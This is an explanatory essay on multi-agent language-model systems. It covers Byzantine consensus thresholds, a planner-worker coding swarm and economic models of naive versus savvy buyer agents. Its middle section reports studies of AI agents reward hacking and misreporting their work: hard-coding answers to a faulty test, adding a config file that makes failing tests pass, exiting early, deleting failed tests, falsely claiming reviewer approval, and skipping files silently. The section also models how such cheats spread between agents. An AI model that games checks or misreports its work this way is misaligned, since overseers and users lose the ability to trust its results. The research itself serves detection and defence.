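Long before language models, computer scientists worked out the minimum a group needs to reach agreement when some members are faulty. Suppose several bakeries share a delivery lorry, and their agents must agree on Monday or Tuesday. One agent, A, proposes a day to the others. Any one agent may be faulty and tell different agents different things.

Three agents can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be faulty. Suppose A tells B and C which day to go to a depot. If A tells B "Monday" and C reports that A said "Tuesday", B can't tell whether C is misreporting or A told them different things. B has to follow A in case A is sound. C has to do the same, so a faulty A can send them on different days.

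Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. If A is sound and says "Monday" to everyone, B hears "Monday" from A and D and can ignore whatever C claims. If A is faulty, B, C and D are all sound. They tell each other what A told them, so all three have the same reports and choose the same day by the same rule.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) generalised this argument. It describes generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, and researchers have since called a member that may do anything at all *Byzantine*. If f members may be Byzantine, the sound ones can be certain to agree only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members. Tolerating one faulty member therefore requires a group of four, and tolerating two requires a group of seven. Each additional faulty member raises the required size by three agents, the faulty one and two sound ones.

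The number of messages grows faster than the number of members. In Lamport and colleagues' method, settling one agent's proposal takes 9 messages in the group of four but 156 in the group of seven, where members must also report what others said they heard. Every bakery pays for these messages and for its own agent's time, even if its agent never makes a mistake.

Some arrangements need fewer agents. Lamport and colleagues show that if agents can sign their messages in a way nobody can forge or alter, agreement is possible with any number of traitors. If a trusted program collects the answers and counts the votes, no agent can tell different members different things, and 2f + 1 agents are enough for a majority to be right when f are faulty. One fault therefore requires three agents, and two faults require five. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this smaller number for language models, on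 the assumption that their errors are not deliberate. That assumption is reasonable for a bakery's own agents but riskier for agents that belong to competitors.

These thresholds show when a suitable procedure exists, but language models may not find one through discussion alone. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave groups of small Qwen3 models random starting numbers between 0 and 50 and asked each group to agree on one of them. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen, and there were no saboteurs, yet the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger of the two models and 15.8% for the smaller, and groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Just mentioning that saboteurs might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

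When Berdoz and colleagues added real saboteurs, the groups mostly ran out of time without agreeing and rarely settled on a bad number. Pappu and colleagues' saboteurs couldn't stall their teams this way, because a vote ended the discussion after four rounds whether or not the team had agreed. A deadline with a vote may therefore be a simple protection against delay.

A simple filter that discards extreme values can also help. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, put two saboteurs among 15 sound agents running on a very small model, and the sound agents agreed in only one of ten trials. When each agent ignored the two highest and two lowest numbers it received, they agreed in all ten. Ignoring six at each end also worked, so a group needs only a rough upper limit on its number of saboteurs. The saboteurs didn't know about the filter and sent extreme numbers, which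 it discarded. A cleverer saboteur could have evaded it by staying within the range of the sound agents' numbers. The filter would also discard the right answer if only one agent knew it and that agent's number was extreme.

### Members that fail, cooperate or look after themselves

Dividing agents into sound and faulty is too simple when they work for different principals, because a sound agent may still defect. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, therefore distinguish three kinds of member:

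- *Byzantine* members may depart from the agreed procedure in any way and for any reason, including breakdown, bad configuration and malice.
- *Altruistic* members follow the procedure exactly, even when they would gain by departing from it.
- *Rational* members depart from it if, and only if, doing so raises their own net benefit.

This exactly describes a population in which some agents fail, some cooperate and some look after themselves. It does not mention capability, so a weak agent that keeps making mistakes and a strong one whose owner wants to wreck the service both count as Byzantine. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) classes honest but weak models as faulty members without bad intentions. A group that admits many weak agents can therefore tolerate fewer saboteurs.

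Aiyer and colleagues designed a procedure that works even if all the non-Byzantine members of a group are selfish, as long as at most (n − 2)/3 of the n members are Byzantine. Tolerating one Byzantine member therefore requires a group of at least five, and tolerating two requires at least eight, in each case one more than in the classical setting.

The procedure also has to make honest work in each member's interest. Members stop serving anyone that fails to send an expected message, and give extra work to anyone that answers late. Where a member can choose between a helpful and an unhelpful message, the procedure makes the unhelpful one take at least as many resources to send. Some offences can be proved from a member's own signed messages. For example, if a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages together prove that it broke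 the promise.

Aiyer and colleagues used this design to build a service in which people store backups on each other's computers. It could copy 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data even if three of the machines failed. The approach is therefore practical, at least among the office colleagues, students and charities they had in mind. A trusted authority decided who could join and gave each member a single identity. An open market where anyone can start another hundred agents would need a similar safeguard to stop one owner's agents from outnumbering the rest.

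### Where language models break the assumptions

The shared errors that make language models poor backups for one another are the most serious problem here too. Suppose each of four agents is wrong 10% of the time and the group can tolerate one faulty member. If the errors are independent, two or more agents are wrong in 5.2% of cases. A group of seven that tolerates two faulty members exceeds its limit in only 2.6% of cases. But if all the agents are wrong on the same jobs, both groups exceed their limits 10% of the time. With the group of seven, the bakery then pays for six extra agents and 156 messages, and the agents still agree on a wrong answer as often as a single agent would give one.

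Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes, although the 87% agreement on wrong answers in the Colombian law test is closer to the second. Using models from different developers should help, but only to a limited extent, because more accurate models tend to share errors.

Language models do not stay in fixed categories of reliable and faulty. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, point out that theories of computer networks often assume well-defined kinds of failure, while a language model's failures can involve meaning and chance. An agent may be right about flour but wrong about sugar, or may misread a message that is ambiguous but not faulty. If it copies a teammate's cheating, the number of faulty agents grows during the job.

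Some models don't fit the definition of rational either. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, o3 withheld information even though it gained nothing from it. That makes it Byzantine in this scheme. A penalty designed for self-interested members might not change its behaviour, although a bonus did.

Language models can also judge what others tell them, an advantage the classical theory leaves out. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of seven could still do well on school mathematics with six faulty members. An agent that can check a calculation doesn't need to count votes. This doesn't contradict the 3f + 1 rule, which guarantees agreement against the worst possible attack, because a weak model that makes arithmetic mistakes is much less disruptive than that. The test also used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models usually got them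 right and weak models often didn't. On a test of which requests a model should refuse, accuracy ranged from 34% to 94% depending on which agents could communicate with each other.

### A strong planner and cheap workers

A team can avoid much of this negotiation by putting a strong model in charge. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, tested this in July 2026. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), Cursor's own account, describes a system in which planner agents divide a job into pieces, without writing any code themselves, and worker agents carry out the pieces. The workers never plan, so they don't vote on the plan.

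The job was to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without its source code or access to the internet. Cursor then ran the result against millions of test queries that the agents had not known about. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the runs had passed 73–85% of the test after four hours, and every configuration eventually reached 100%. The costs were very different:

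| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Replacing the workers with Composer, Cursor's own inexpensive model, cut the cost by 74% when Opus was the planner and by 89% when Fable was. In the cheapest run, the workers cost $411 in total, and the planner accounted for about two thirds of the bill although it produced only a small share of the tokens.

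The company was testing a product it sells, and it used only one program. Software is also an unusually favourable case, because a compiler rejects many mistakes and the manual describes exactly what the program should do. The Decoder reports that the workers' model, Composer 2.5, scores about as well on benchmarks as GPT-5.5, at $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. The test is good evidence that a cheap model can follow a strong one's plan, but weaker evidence about teams with a large gap in capability.

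Several agents share the work of repairing mistakes. When two workers make conflicting changes, a neutral agent settles the conflict. When a file grows too large, workers flag it and an outside agent splits it up. Any agent may fix code outside its own area, and the compiler then shows what else has to change. Cursor also tried using one reviewer that read the worker's whole transcript, another that read only its output, and a third that read only the codebase. None caught everything, but together they were more reliable because they tended to miss different mistakes.

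How Cursor organised the agents mattered at least as much as which models it used. When Grok 4.5 did all the work under Cursor's previous system, the agents produced more than 70,000 conflicting changes within two hours, and Cursor had to stop the run. Under the new system, agents running the same model produced fewer than 1,000. In an older design, a single agent resolved all the conflicts, but it delayed the work more than it helped.

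The planner can also create more work for the worker agents. Fable used fewer tokens than Opus to plan, but its workers needed far more to finish, and the run cost $895 more in total. Since all the agents worked for Cursor, it got the saving and paid the extra cost. If another firm had supplied the workers for a fixed fee, that firm would have paid for the extra work, and the planner's owner would have had little reason to ask for a better plan.

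## How cheating and false reports spread between agents

Cursor checked its agents' database against queries they had never seen, so a worker had little to gain from faking a result. Many checks are easier to fool. Suppose several agents keep a bakery's stock records, and a program raises a flag whenever the flour on the shelves doesn't match the books. One agent can't account for a missing sack, so it invents a spillage, and the flag clears. The other agents read the same log and learn that this trick works. Even if none of them copies it, the purchasing agent will base next week's order on the false record.

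Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it rather than doing the work. The first agent defected rather than failed, because it could have reported the missing sack.

### One faulty test

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how such cheating spreads. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and predictions before each one. They covered 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Every agent got a programming problem and a visible set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so any correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the answer it expects. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail one test, or stop and report the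 problem.

The table shows how often agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in different situations.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone | 7% |
| Alone, after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
| In a team whose shared record held only honest work | 4% |
| In a team whose shared record held an accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

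The gap between 4% and 94% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. In that experiment, the cheats came from live teammates working on the same problem, so agents that saw one were more likely to have a problem that was easy to cheat on. When Vaid planted the record instead, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. It raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

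An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted learns a method and also gets a sign that the method is allowed, and the sign seems to matter more. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Telling lone agents that the system accepts whatever passes the visible tests, without showing them a cheat, led 30 of 68 to cheat. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

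But 68% is still a lot, so the method must matter too. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that every honest solution failed. Some agents may also have been unsure which answer was right. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut GPT-4.1's copying from 86% to 44%, but Luna's only from 95% to 81%.

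The habit carried over to new work. Some agents saw an accepted cheat in their first record, then got a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. They cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session may therefore be an easy way to stop the habit, as long as the old record isn't carried into it.

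### Networks and warnings

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code its six neighbours had written in the previous round. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

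On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although there was a planted cheater there too. Whether cheating spreads evidently depends a great deal on the task. It also depends on how well honest work is going. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

Honest agents could greatly reduce the spread by speaking up early. Without a warning, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 18 of 84 did. In another experiment, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. A chat message from the cheater recommending its own method made no difference.

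The same warning did far less once the system had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the shared record had almost no effect: 78 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat with the note there, compared with 81 without it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before then. Excluding the cheater later would still leave its method in the record for others to find.

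These results all come from programming problems that were impossible to pass honestly, which are rarer in ordinary work. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, including every live agent in the teams and networks, so those groups were uniform. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments.

Real agents occasionally produce the first cheat themselves. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and announced that the conversion was complete. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, the signal that did most to spread cheating in Vaid's experiments. If sessions are independent, a 2% rate gives a team an 87% chance of at least one serious false report in 100 sessions.

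### Which models copy

In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model tested and two small open models cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found nearly the opposite order. They first trained two small open-weight models, which anyone can download, to fool an exploitable checker. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly learned to add a configuration file that makes failing tests show up as passes. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, learned to end the program with a success signal before any test could fail. Hu and colleagues then gave agents running on 14 other models reference examples of passing code that the two cheating models had written for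 other tasks. The table shows how often some of those agents produced a confirmed cheat after seeing ten examples.

| Model | Configuration file | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
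| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The results may differ partly because the model versions differ. Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, and Vaid tested an even later version. But that can't explain why GPT-5.5 almost never copied here while the GPT-5.6 models copied readily in Vaid's tests. The kind of cheat may matter more. As Hu and colleagues point out, a configuration file looks like part of an ordinary test setup. An agent might therefore include it without realizing what it does, which would be failure rather than defection. Vaid's agents had to write in the wrong answer themselves, against an explicit rule.

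GPT-5.5 was also less resistant than the table suggests. When its first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it then cheated in 14.5% of cases after three examples of the configuration file and in 24.9% after ten.

Some of the weaker models may have low rates because they did not understand a trick well enough to reproduce it, rather than because they were unwilling to cheat.

A third experiment seems at first to contradict both, because none of its agents copied an earlier cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, built a small code repository for a shop's checkout, with three tax-calculation tests that no single tax rate could satisfy. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 80 of the 200 runs, the code already contained a cheat, with a comment saying someone had approved it.

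This fits Vaid's finding for Claude Opus 5.5 but provides little evidence about the models that did copy. The old cheat stayed in place in all 80 runs. An agent that won't cheat may still leave a cheat where the next agent will read it. In a real shop, customers would also keep paying the wrong tax.

### When a cheat grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes common. Suppose each agent sees *k* earlier submissions that passed the check. If exactly one of them is a cheat, the agent copies it with probability θ. If none is, the agent solves the task honestly with probability *u*. While cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing work by

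R = k × θ / u

Cheats spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose agents see five submissions and have a 10% chance of copying. On an easy task that they solve 80% of the time, R is 0.625, so a 1% share of cheats shrinks to about 0.6%. On a hard task that they solve 25% of the time, R is 2, so the share doubles. Agents are no more dishonest on the hard task, but cheats make up a larger share of the submissions because there is less honest work.

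A strong agent therefore protects a group just by solving more of its problems. Cheats spread fastest through agents that can copy them but can't do the job without them. But a strong agent can also make a weak agent's cheat more dangerous. Gemma's early exit was crude, and few agents copied it. Hu and colleagues passed it along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, and the agents added code comments that justified the trick more and more persuasively. After six steps, the researchers showed the new version to other models that had just failed a task. With ten examples, Llama-3.3-70B cheated in 38.1% of cases, up from none with Gemma's original, and Qwen3-235B cheated in 79.1%, up from 16.1%.

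Cheating can also spread through the plans one agent writes for another. When the Qwen cheater wrote the plans, every model that Hu and colleagues tested as a coder produced some cheats. Llama-3.3-70B cheated on 40.9% of problems when the planner could revise its plan along the way. With an honest planner, there were almost no cheats.

### Whether cheaper models cheat more

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test that measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion, so its shortcut would have harmed that team.

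| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

For a buyer, a model's developer and generation seem to be a better guide to cheating than its price, although cheaper models, such as Google's smaller Flash models and many open-weight models, look worse at first glance. Opus 5.5 cheated no more than the more capable Fable 5.2, and about ten percentage points less than its predecessor, Opus 5. In Hu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the configuration file equally often. The low-priced Claude Haiku 5.5 never cheated in Mawer's runs. These estimates are rough, and Gray Swan's range for Opus 5.5 runs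 from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Whether an agent cheats may depend more on how weak it is for the job than on how cheap it is. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) put models in an environment that hid the answers well and found that nearly all of them still tried to get at the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. A weak agent finds more of its work hard, so it has more occasions to cheat. A strong agent may have just as many if its principal saves the hardest jobs for it.

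A model with a low cheating rate in Gray Swan's test may still behave badly around other agents. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated only 7% of the time when it worked alone.

### Believing a false report

A false report can do harm even if no other agent imitates it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 frontier agents to review sets of files. In two-thirds of runs the agent skipped some files, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. Runs with unreported skips missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. Asking the agent directly may not reveal the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it.

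The damage a false report does depends on who believes it. Anthropic tested this with a listening agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripts rather than models, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

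Routing accuracy fell as the scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 was the most accurate, staying near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, and the other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. Averaging is a form of the compromise that limited the damage from saboteurs in Pappu and colleagues' teams, but it still counts the liar's reports. The second rule is short enough to run as ordinary code alongside a weak agent.

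Telling weak agents to be more suspicious could backfire. In a second test, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong choice, while those known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. These groups needed to take information from a single agent more seriously, as a team must when one honest agent warns it about a faulty test.

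### Who pays when vigilance is unequal

Suppose two bakeries, one with a strong agent and one with a weak agent, choose delivery routes using the same four scouts, and each wrong choice costs $50. At the accuracies Anthropic measured, mistakes over 100 deliveries would cost the strong agent's bakery $750 and the weak agent's bakery $1,900. The weak agent's bakery bears the extra $1,150 because its agent believed the lies. All of that is a net loss if the liar gains nothing. But if the liar is a haulier steering work to its own slow lorries, part of it is a transfer to the haulier, which has exploited the weak agent.

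When the agents share records, a false report that fools the weak agent also harms the strong agent's principal. Once the weak agent has entered the report in the stock log, the strong agent must either spend time checking the entry or risk ordering the wrong amount of flour.

Honest agents can also lose business. Under Vaid's rules, an agent that cheated had its work accepted, while one that reported the faulty test did not. Hu and colleagues asked coordinating agents to assign each task to one of four coders, based on the coders' past pass rates and other information. Several coordinators chose the coder trained to cheat more often than they chose the same model without that training. The cheater's principal gets more work, at least until someone discovers the faults, and the customers pay for code that doesn't work as it should.

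A vigilant agent could spare the others much of this by warning them early, but its principal may have little reason to want that. If all the agents work for one bakery, the warning saves the bakery money. If they work for competing bakeries, the strong agent can protect its principal by quietly ignoring the lying scout, whether or not the others find out. The haulier then keeps its gullible customers and has no reason to stop lying.

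## Economic models of sophisticated and naive players

Strong agents can protect weak ones without warning them. If enough bakeries' agents compare prices carefully, a wholesaler has to keep its price low to win their orders, and bakeries with careless agents may pay that low price too. But strong agents can also benefit at the expense of weak ones, for example when fees that weak agents overlook fund the discounts that strong agents get.

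Economists call a buyer *sophisticated* (or savvy) if it knows the prices on offer or understands how sellers will behave, and *naive* if it doesn't. A strong agent will usually be more sophisticated than a weak one, though a weak agent with a good checklist may do just as well. Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, sorts markets by how a growing share of sophisticated buyers affects buyers overall. The effect is a *search externality* if all buyers become better off and a *ripoff externality* if they become worse off. In some markets neither group affects the other.

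### When careful buyers protect careless ones

Armstrong illustrates the search externality with Varian's 1980 model. Suppose two wholesalers sell identical flour, which costs them $20 a sack and is worth $36 to every bakery. Strong agents check both prices and buy the cheaper flour. Weak agents pick a wholesaler at random and buy unless the price is above $36. Each wholesaler charges everyone the same price.

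If all the agents are weak, neither wholesaler has any reason to charge less than $36. If all are strong, the wholesalers undercut each other until the price is $20. In a mixed population, a high price earns more from the weak agents that turn up anyway, while a price just below the rival's wins all the strong ones. No fixed price is stable, so the wholesalers keep changing their prices unpredictably, like shops with irregular sales. The formula in Armstrong's paper gives these average prices:

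| Share of strong agents | Strong agents pay | Weak agents pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $36.00 |
| 20% | $32.10 | $32.97 |
| 50% | $27.21 | $28.79 |
| 80% | $22.90 | $24.39 |
| 100% | $20.00 | – |

When half the agents are strong, a bakery with a weak agent saves more than $7 a sack because other bakeries' agents compare prices. Adding more wholesalers would not help that bakery. With four wholesalers instead of two, strong agents would pay $25.64 and weak ones $30.36, because each wholesaler would be less likely to be the cheapest and would rely more on weak agents, which choose a wholesaler at random.

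Too few bakeries pay for strong agents, because weak agents get much of the benefit. Suppose a strong agent adds 80 cents to the cost of each sack. In Armstrong's example, converted to these prices, about 95% of bakeries get one, and every bakery spends about $21.60 a sack in total. The rest don't upgrade because if every bakery had a strong agent, both wholesalers would charge $20 and comparing prices would save nothing.

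Trying to protect the remaining 5% can backfire. A few of them will occasionally pay close to $36, so a regulator might cap the price at $24. The cap cuts the differences between prices by three quarters, so a strong agent no longer saves its 80 cents. The bakeries stop paying for strong agents, both wholesalers charge $24, and every bakery is $2.40 a sack worse off than before the cap.

The protection also depends on everyone getting the same price. If wholesalers can recognise strong agents, they will sell flour to those agents for $20 and charge the weak ones $36, however many strong agents there are. This assumption may be the least likely to hold for AI, since an agent's writing style or technical details could reveal which model it runs on. Haggling removes the protection even if sellers recognise nobody, because the low price one agent negotiates isn't available to the next. Strong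 agents should therefore protect weak ones better in shops with posted prices than in a market like Project Deal.

### When careless buyers fund the discount

Suppose a delivery of flour costs a wholesaler $100. The wholesaler's terms add a $20 charge for any buyer that did not register its unloading bay the day before. Half the buyers are naive and don't think about the charge when they choose a wholesaler. The other half know about it and register, which takes $5 worth of effort.

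The charge brings in an average of $10 per delivery. Wholesalers compete for this money by cutting their advertised price to $90. Naive buyers pay $110, which is $10 above cost. Sophisticated buyers pay $90 and spend $5 on registering, for a total of $95, which is $5 below cost. Of each $10 that a naive buyer overpays, $5 goes to a sophisticated buyer and $5 is a net loss, because it is spent on avoiding a charge that serves no purpose. The wholesalers break even, so a regulator looking for excessive profits would find none.

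*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why an honest rival can't win naive buyers by charging $100 with no extras and telling everyone about the $20 charge. Once a naive buyer understands the warning, it can stay with its old wholesaler, register its bay and spend $95 instead of $100. The old wholesaler has no reason to educate its customers either, since it would lose $20 on each. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

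The curse holds as long as the discount is worth more than the effort of avoiding the charge:

share of naive buyers × charge > effort of avoiding it

Here the naive share must be above 5/20, or 25%. If it is 20%, the advertised price is $96 and a buyer that avoids the charge spends $101 in total, so that buyer prefers an honest offer of $100. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, sellers then disclose the charge and cut it to $5, which everyone pays on top of a price of $95.

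Above the threshold, each buyer that becomes sophisticated raises the amount the others spend. If the naive share falls from 50% to 30%, the advertised price rises to $94. Sophisticated buyers then spend $99 and naive ones $114, both $4 more than before. Sophisticated buyers would also lose from a ban on the charge, so they have a reason to oppose one. Armstrong's example is British banking in 2006, when fees for unauthorised overdrafts brought in about 30% of the revenue from current accounts. About three quarters of customers paid no such fees, while 1.4 million paid more than £500 each.

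Naive buyers can improve a deal even without a hidden charge. Suppose each of two mills makes a flour that has a 50% chance of suiting any given bakery. Suitable flour is worth $20 more than it costs to make, and unsuitable flour is worth only what it costs. If no agent can tell which flour will suit its bakery, the mills compete on price alone, and each bakery gains $10 on average. If every agent can tell, each mill can charge more to bakeries that only its flour suits. Under the formulas in Armstrong's paper, bakeries then gain $5 on average, and the mills make a profit of $10 per bakery.

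Any one bakery still gains about $5 by getting the better agent, whatever the others do. If the better agent costs $1, every bakery will get it and end up with $4 instead of $10. The total gain rises from $10 to $14 because less flour goes to bakeries it doesn't suit, but the mills get more than the whole increase. The agents in Project Swap knew too little about their users' tastes, and in a market like this one, fixing that problem for all buyers could leave them worse off.

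### Hidden charges when attention is cheap

An AI agent can read the small print for a few cents. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, hidden charges are easier to sustain when they are cheaper to avoid. If avoiding the $20 charge costs 5 cents rather than $5, the share of naive buyers needed to sustain it falls from 25% to 0.25%, or one in 400. With 1% of buyers naive, the advertised price would be $99.80. Sophisticated buyers would spend $99.85, including the 5 cents, and so would have no interest in an honest offer of $100. Naive buyers would pay $119.80.

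The threshold also depends on how much agents remember. Suppose a supply contract covers four deliveries, each with a $20 charge that costs $5 to avoid. If naive agents pay all four times, the threshold stays at 25%. If they learn after paying twice, sellers collect half as much from them and the threshold rises to 50%. If they learn after paying once, it rises to 100%, and the model no longer predicts that sellers will hide the charge. An agent that starts every job with an empty memory never learns, so keeping a record of past charges could protect other buyers as well as its principal.

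Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, which these economic models of human buyers leave out. Gabaix and Laibson apply their condition to each hidden charge separately. Suppose again that avoiding a $20 charge costs $5. If 20% of buyers miss each charge, none passes the 25% threshold for profitable hiding. But suppose 40% of buyers use the same weak model, which misses half of all charges, while everyone else's agent misses none. The average is still 20%, but 40% of buyers now miss half the charges and nobody misses the rest. Sellers can profitably hide the charges that the model misses, and can identify them by testing the model themselves.

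A wholesaler gains nothing by teaching naive buyers to avoid the charge, but a company that sells purchasing agents could ask up to $15 per delivery for an agent that avoids it for them. Buyers would pay for one only if they knew what they were losing, and the Project Deal participants didn't. An agent that earned its commission from wholesalers could also steer naive buyers to the most expensive product, as salespeople who earn commission from suppliers do in a model Armstrong describes.

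### Actions that reinforce or offset each other

In these markets a naive buyer affects others mostly through the price. More generally, the effect of a naive minority depends on how everyone else responds to it. *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) models populations in which some members predict events better than others. A few naive players can sway the whole outcome when actions are *strategic complements*, meaning that one player's action gives others a reason to do the same. When actions are *strategic substitutes*, one player's action gives others a reason to do the opposite, so the sophisticated players largely correct the naive players' mistakes.

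A seller's most profitable price often rises with the prices others charge, so a minority of naive sellers can keep the average price high. Suppose wheat becomes cheaper, and a wholesaler's most profitable price is now $2 plus 90% of the average price. If all wholesalers were sophisticated, their price would fall from $30 to $20. But suppose a quarter of them are naive and keep charging $30. The sophisticated wholesalers then charge $26.92, and the average is $27.69, compared with $22.50 if they had charged $20. The average falls by less than a quarter of the $10 it would have fallen if all the wholesalers were sophisticated.

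Production often works the other way, since a mill should make less flour when others make more. Suppose the ideal output falls from 30,000 sacks per mill to 20,000, but a quarter of the millers don't notice and keep making 30,000. If a mill's most profitable output is 38,000 sacks minus 90% of the average output, the sophisticated millers cut theirs to about 18,700. The average is then about 21,500, compared with 22,500 if they had made 20,000 each.

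These two cases also differ in who loses from the mistake. When actions reinforce each other, sophisticated players do best by staying close to the naive ones, so the naive players lose little compared with the others, but everyone may do badly. When actions offset each other, sophisticated players move far from the naive ones, who bear much more of the loss from their own mistake. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, argue that this also affects how many people are naive, because people take more care when they would lose more from a mistake.

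They review experiments on both cases, including several of their own. In one, groups of four people repeatedly set prices that reinforced each other. Halfway through, the experimenters changed the payoffs so that the equilibrium average price fell from 18 to 6. Some groups saw their payoffs adjusted for the general price level, and their prices fell quickly. Others saw unadjusted payoffs, which look bigger when prices are high. Their prices took much longer to fall, and in the meantime players earned about half of what they could have.

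Few of these players were confused themselves. When people with the unadjusted figures played against three computers that always responded optimally, they cut their prices almost at once. Players in the human groups apparently kept prices high because they expected the others to. Making every agent in a market strong may therefore not be enough if the agents still think they are dealing with weak ones.

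In a later experiment, Fehr and Tyran compared reinforcing and offsetting prices directly. Theory predicted how many rounds a group of four would take to adjust if its naive members expected last round's average price to continue:

| Group | Reinforcing | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Four naive players | 12 rounds | 12 rounds |
| Three naive, one sophisticated | 11 rounds | 2 rounds |

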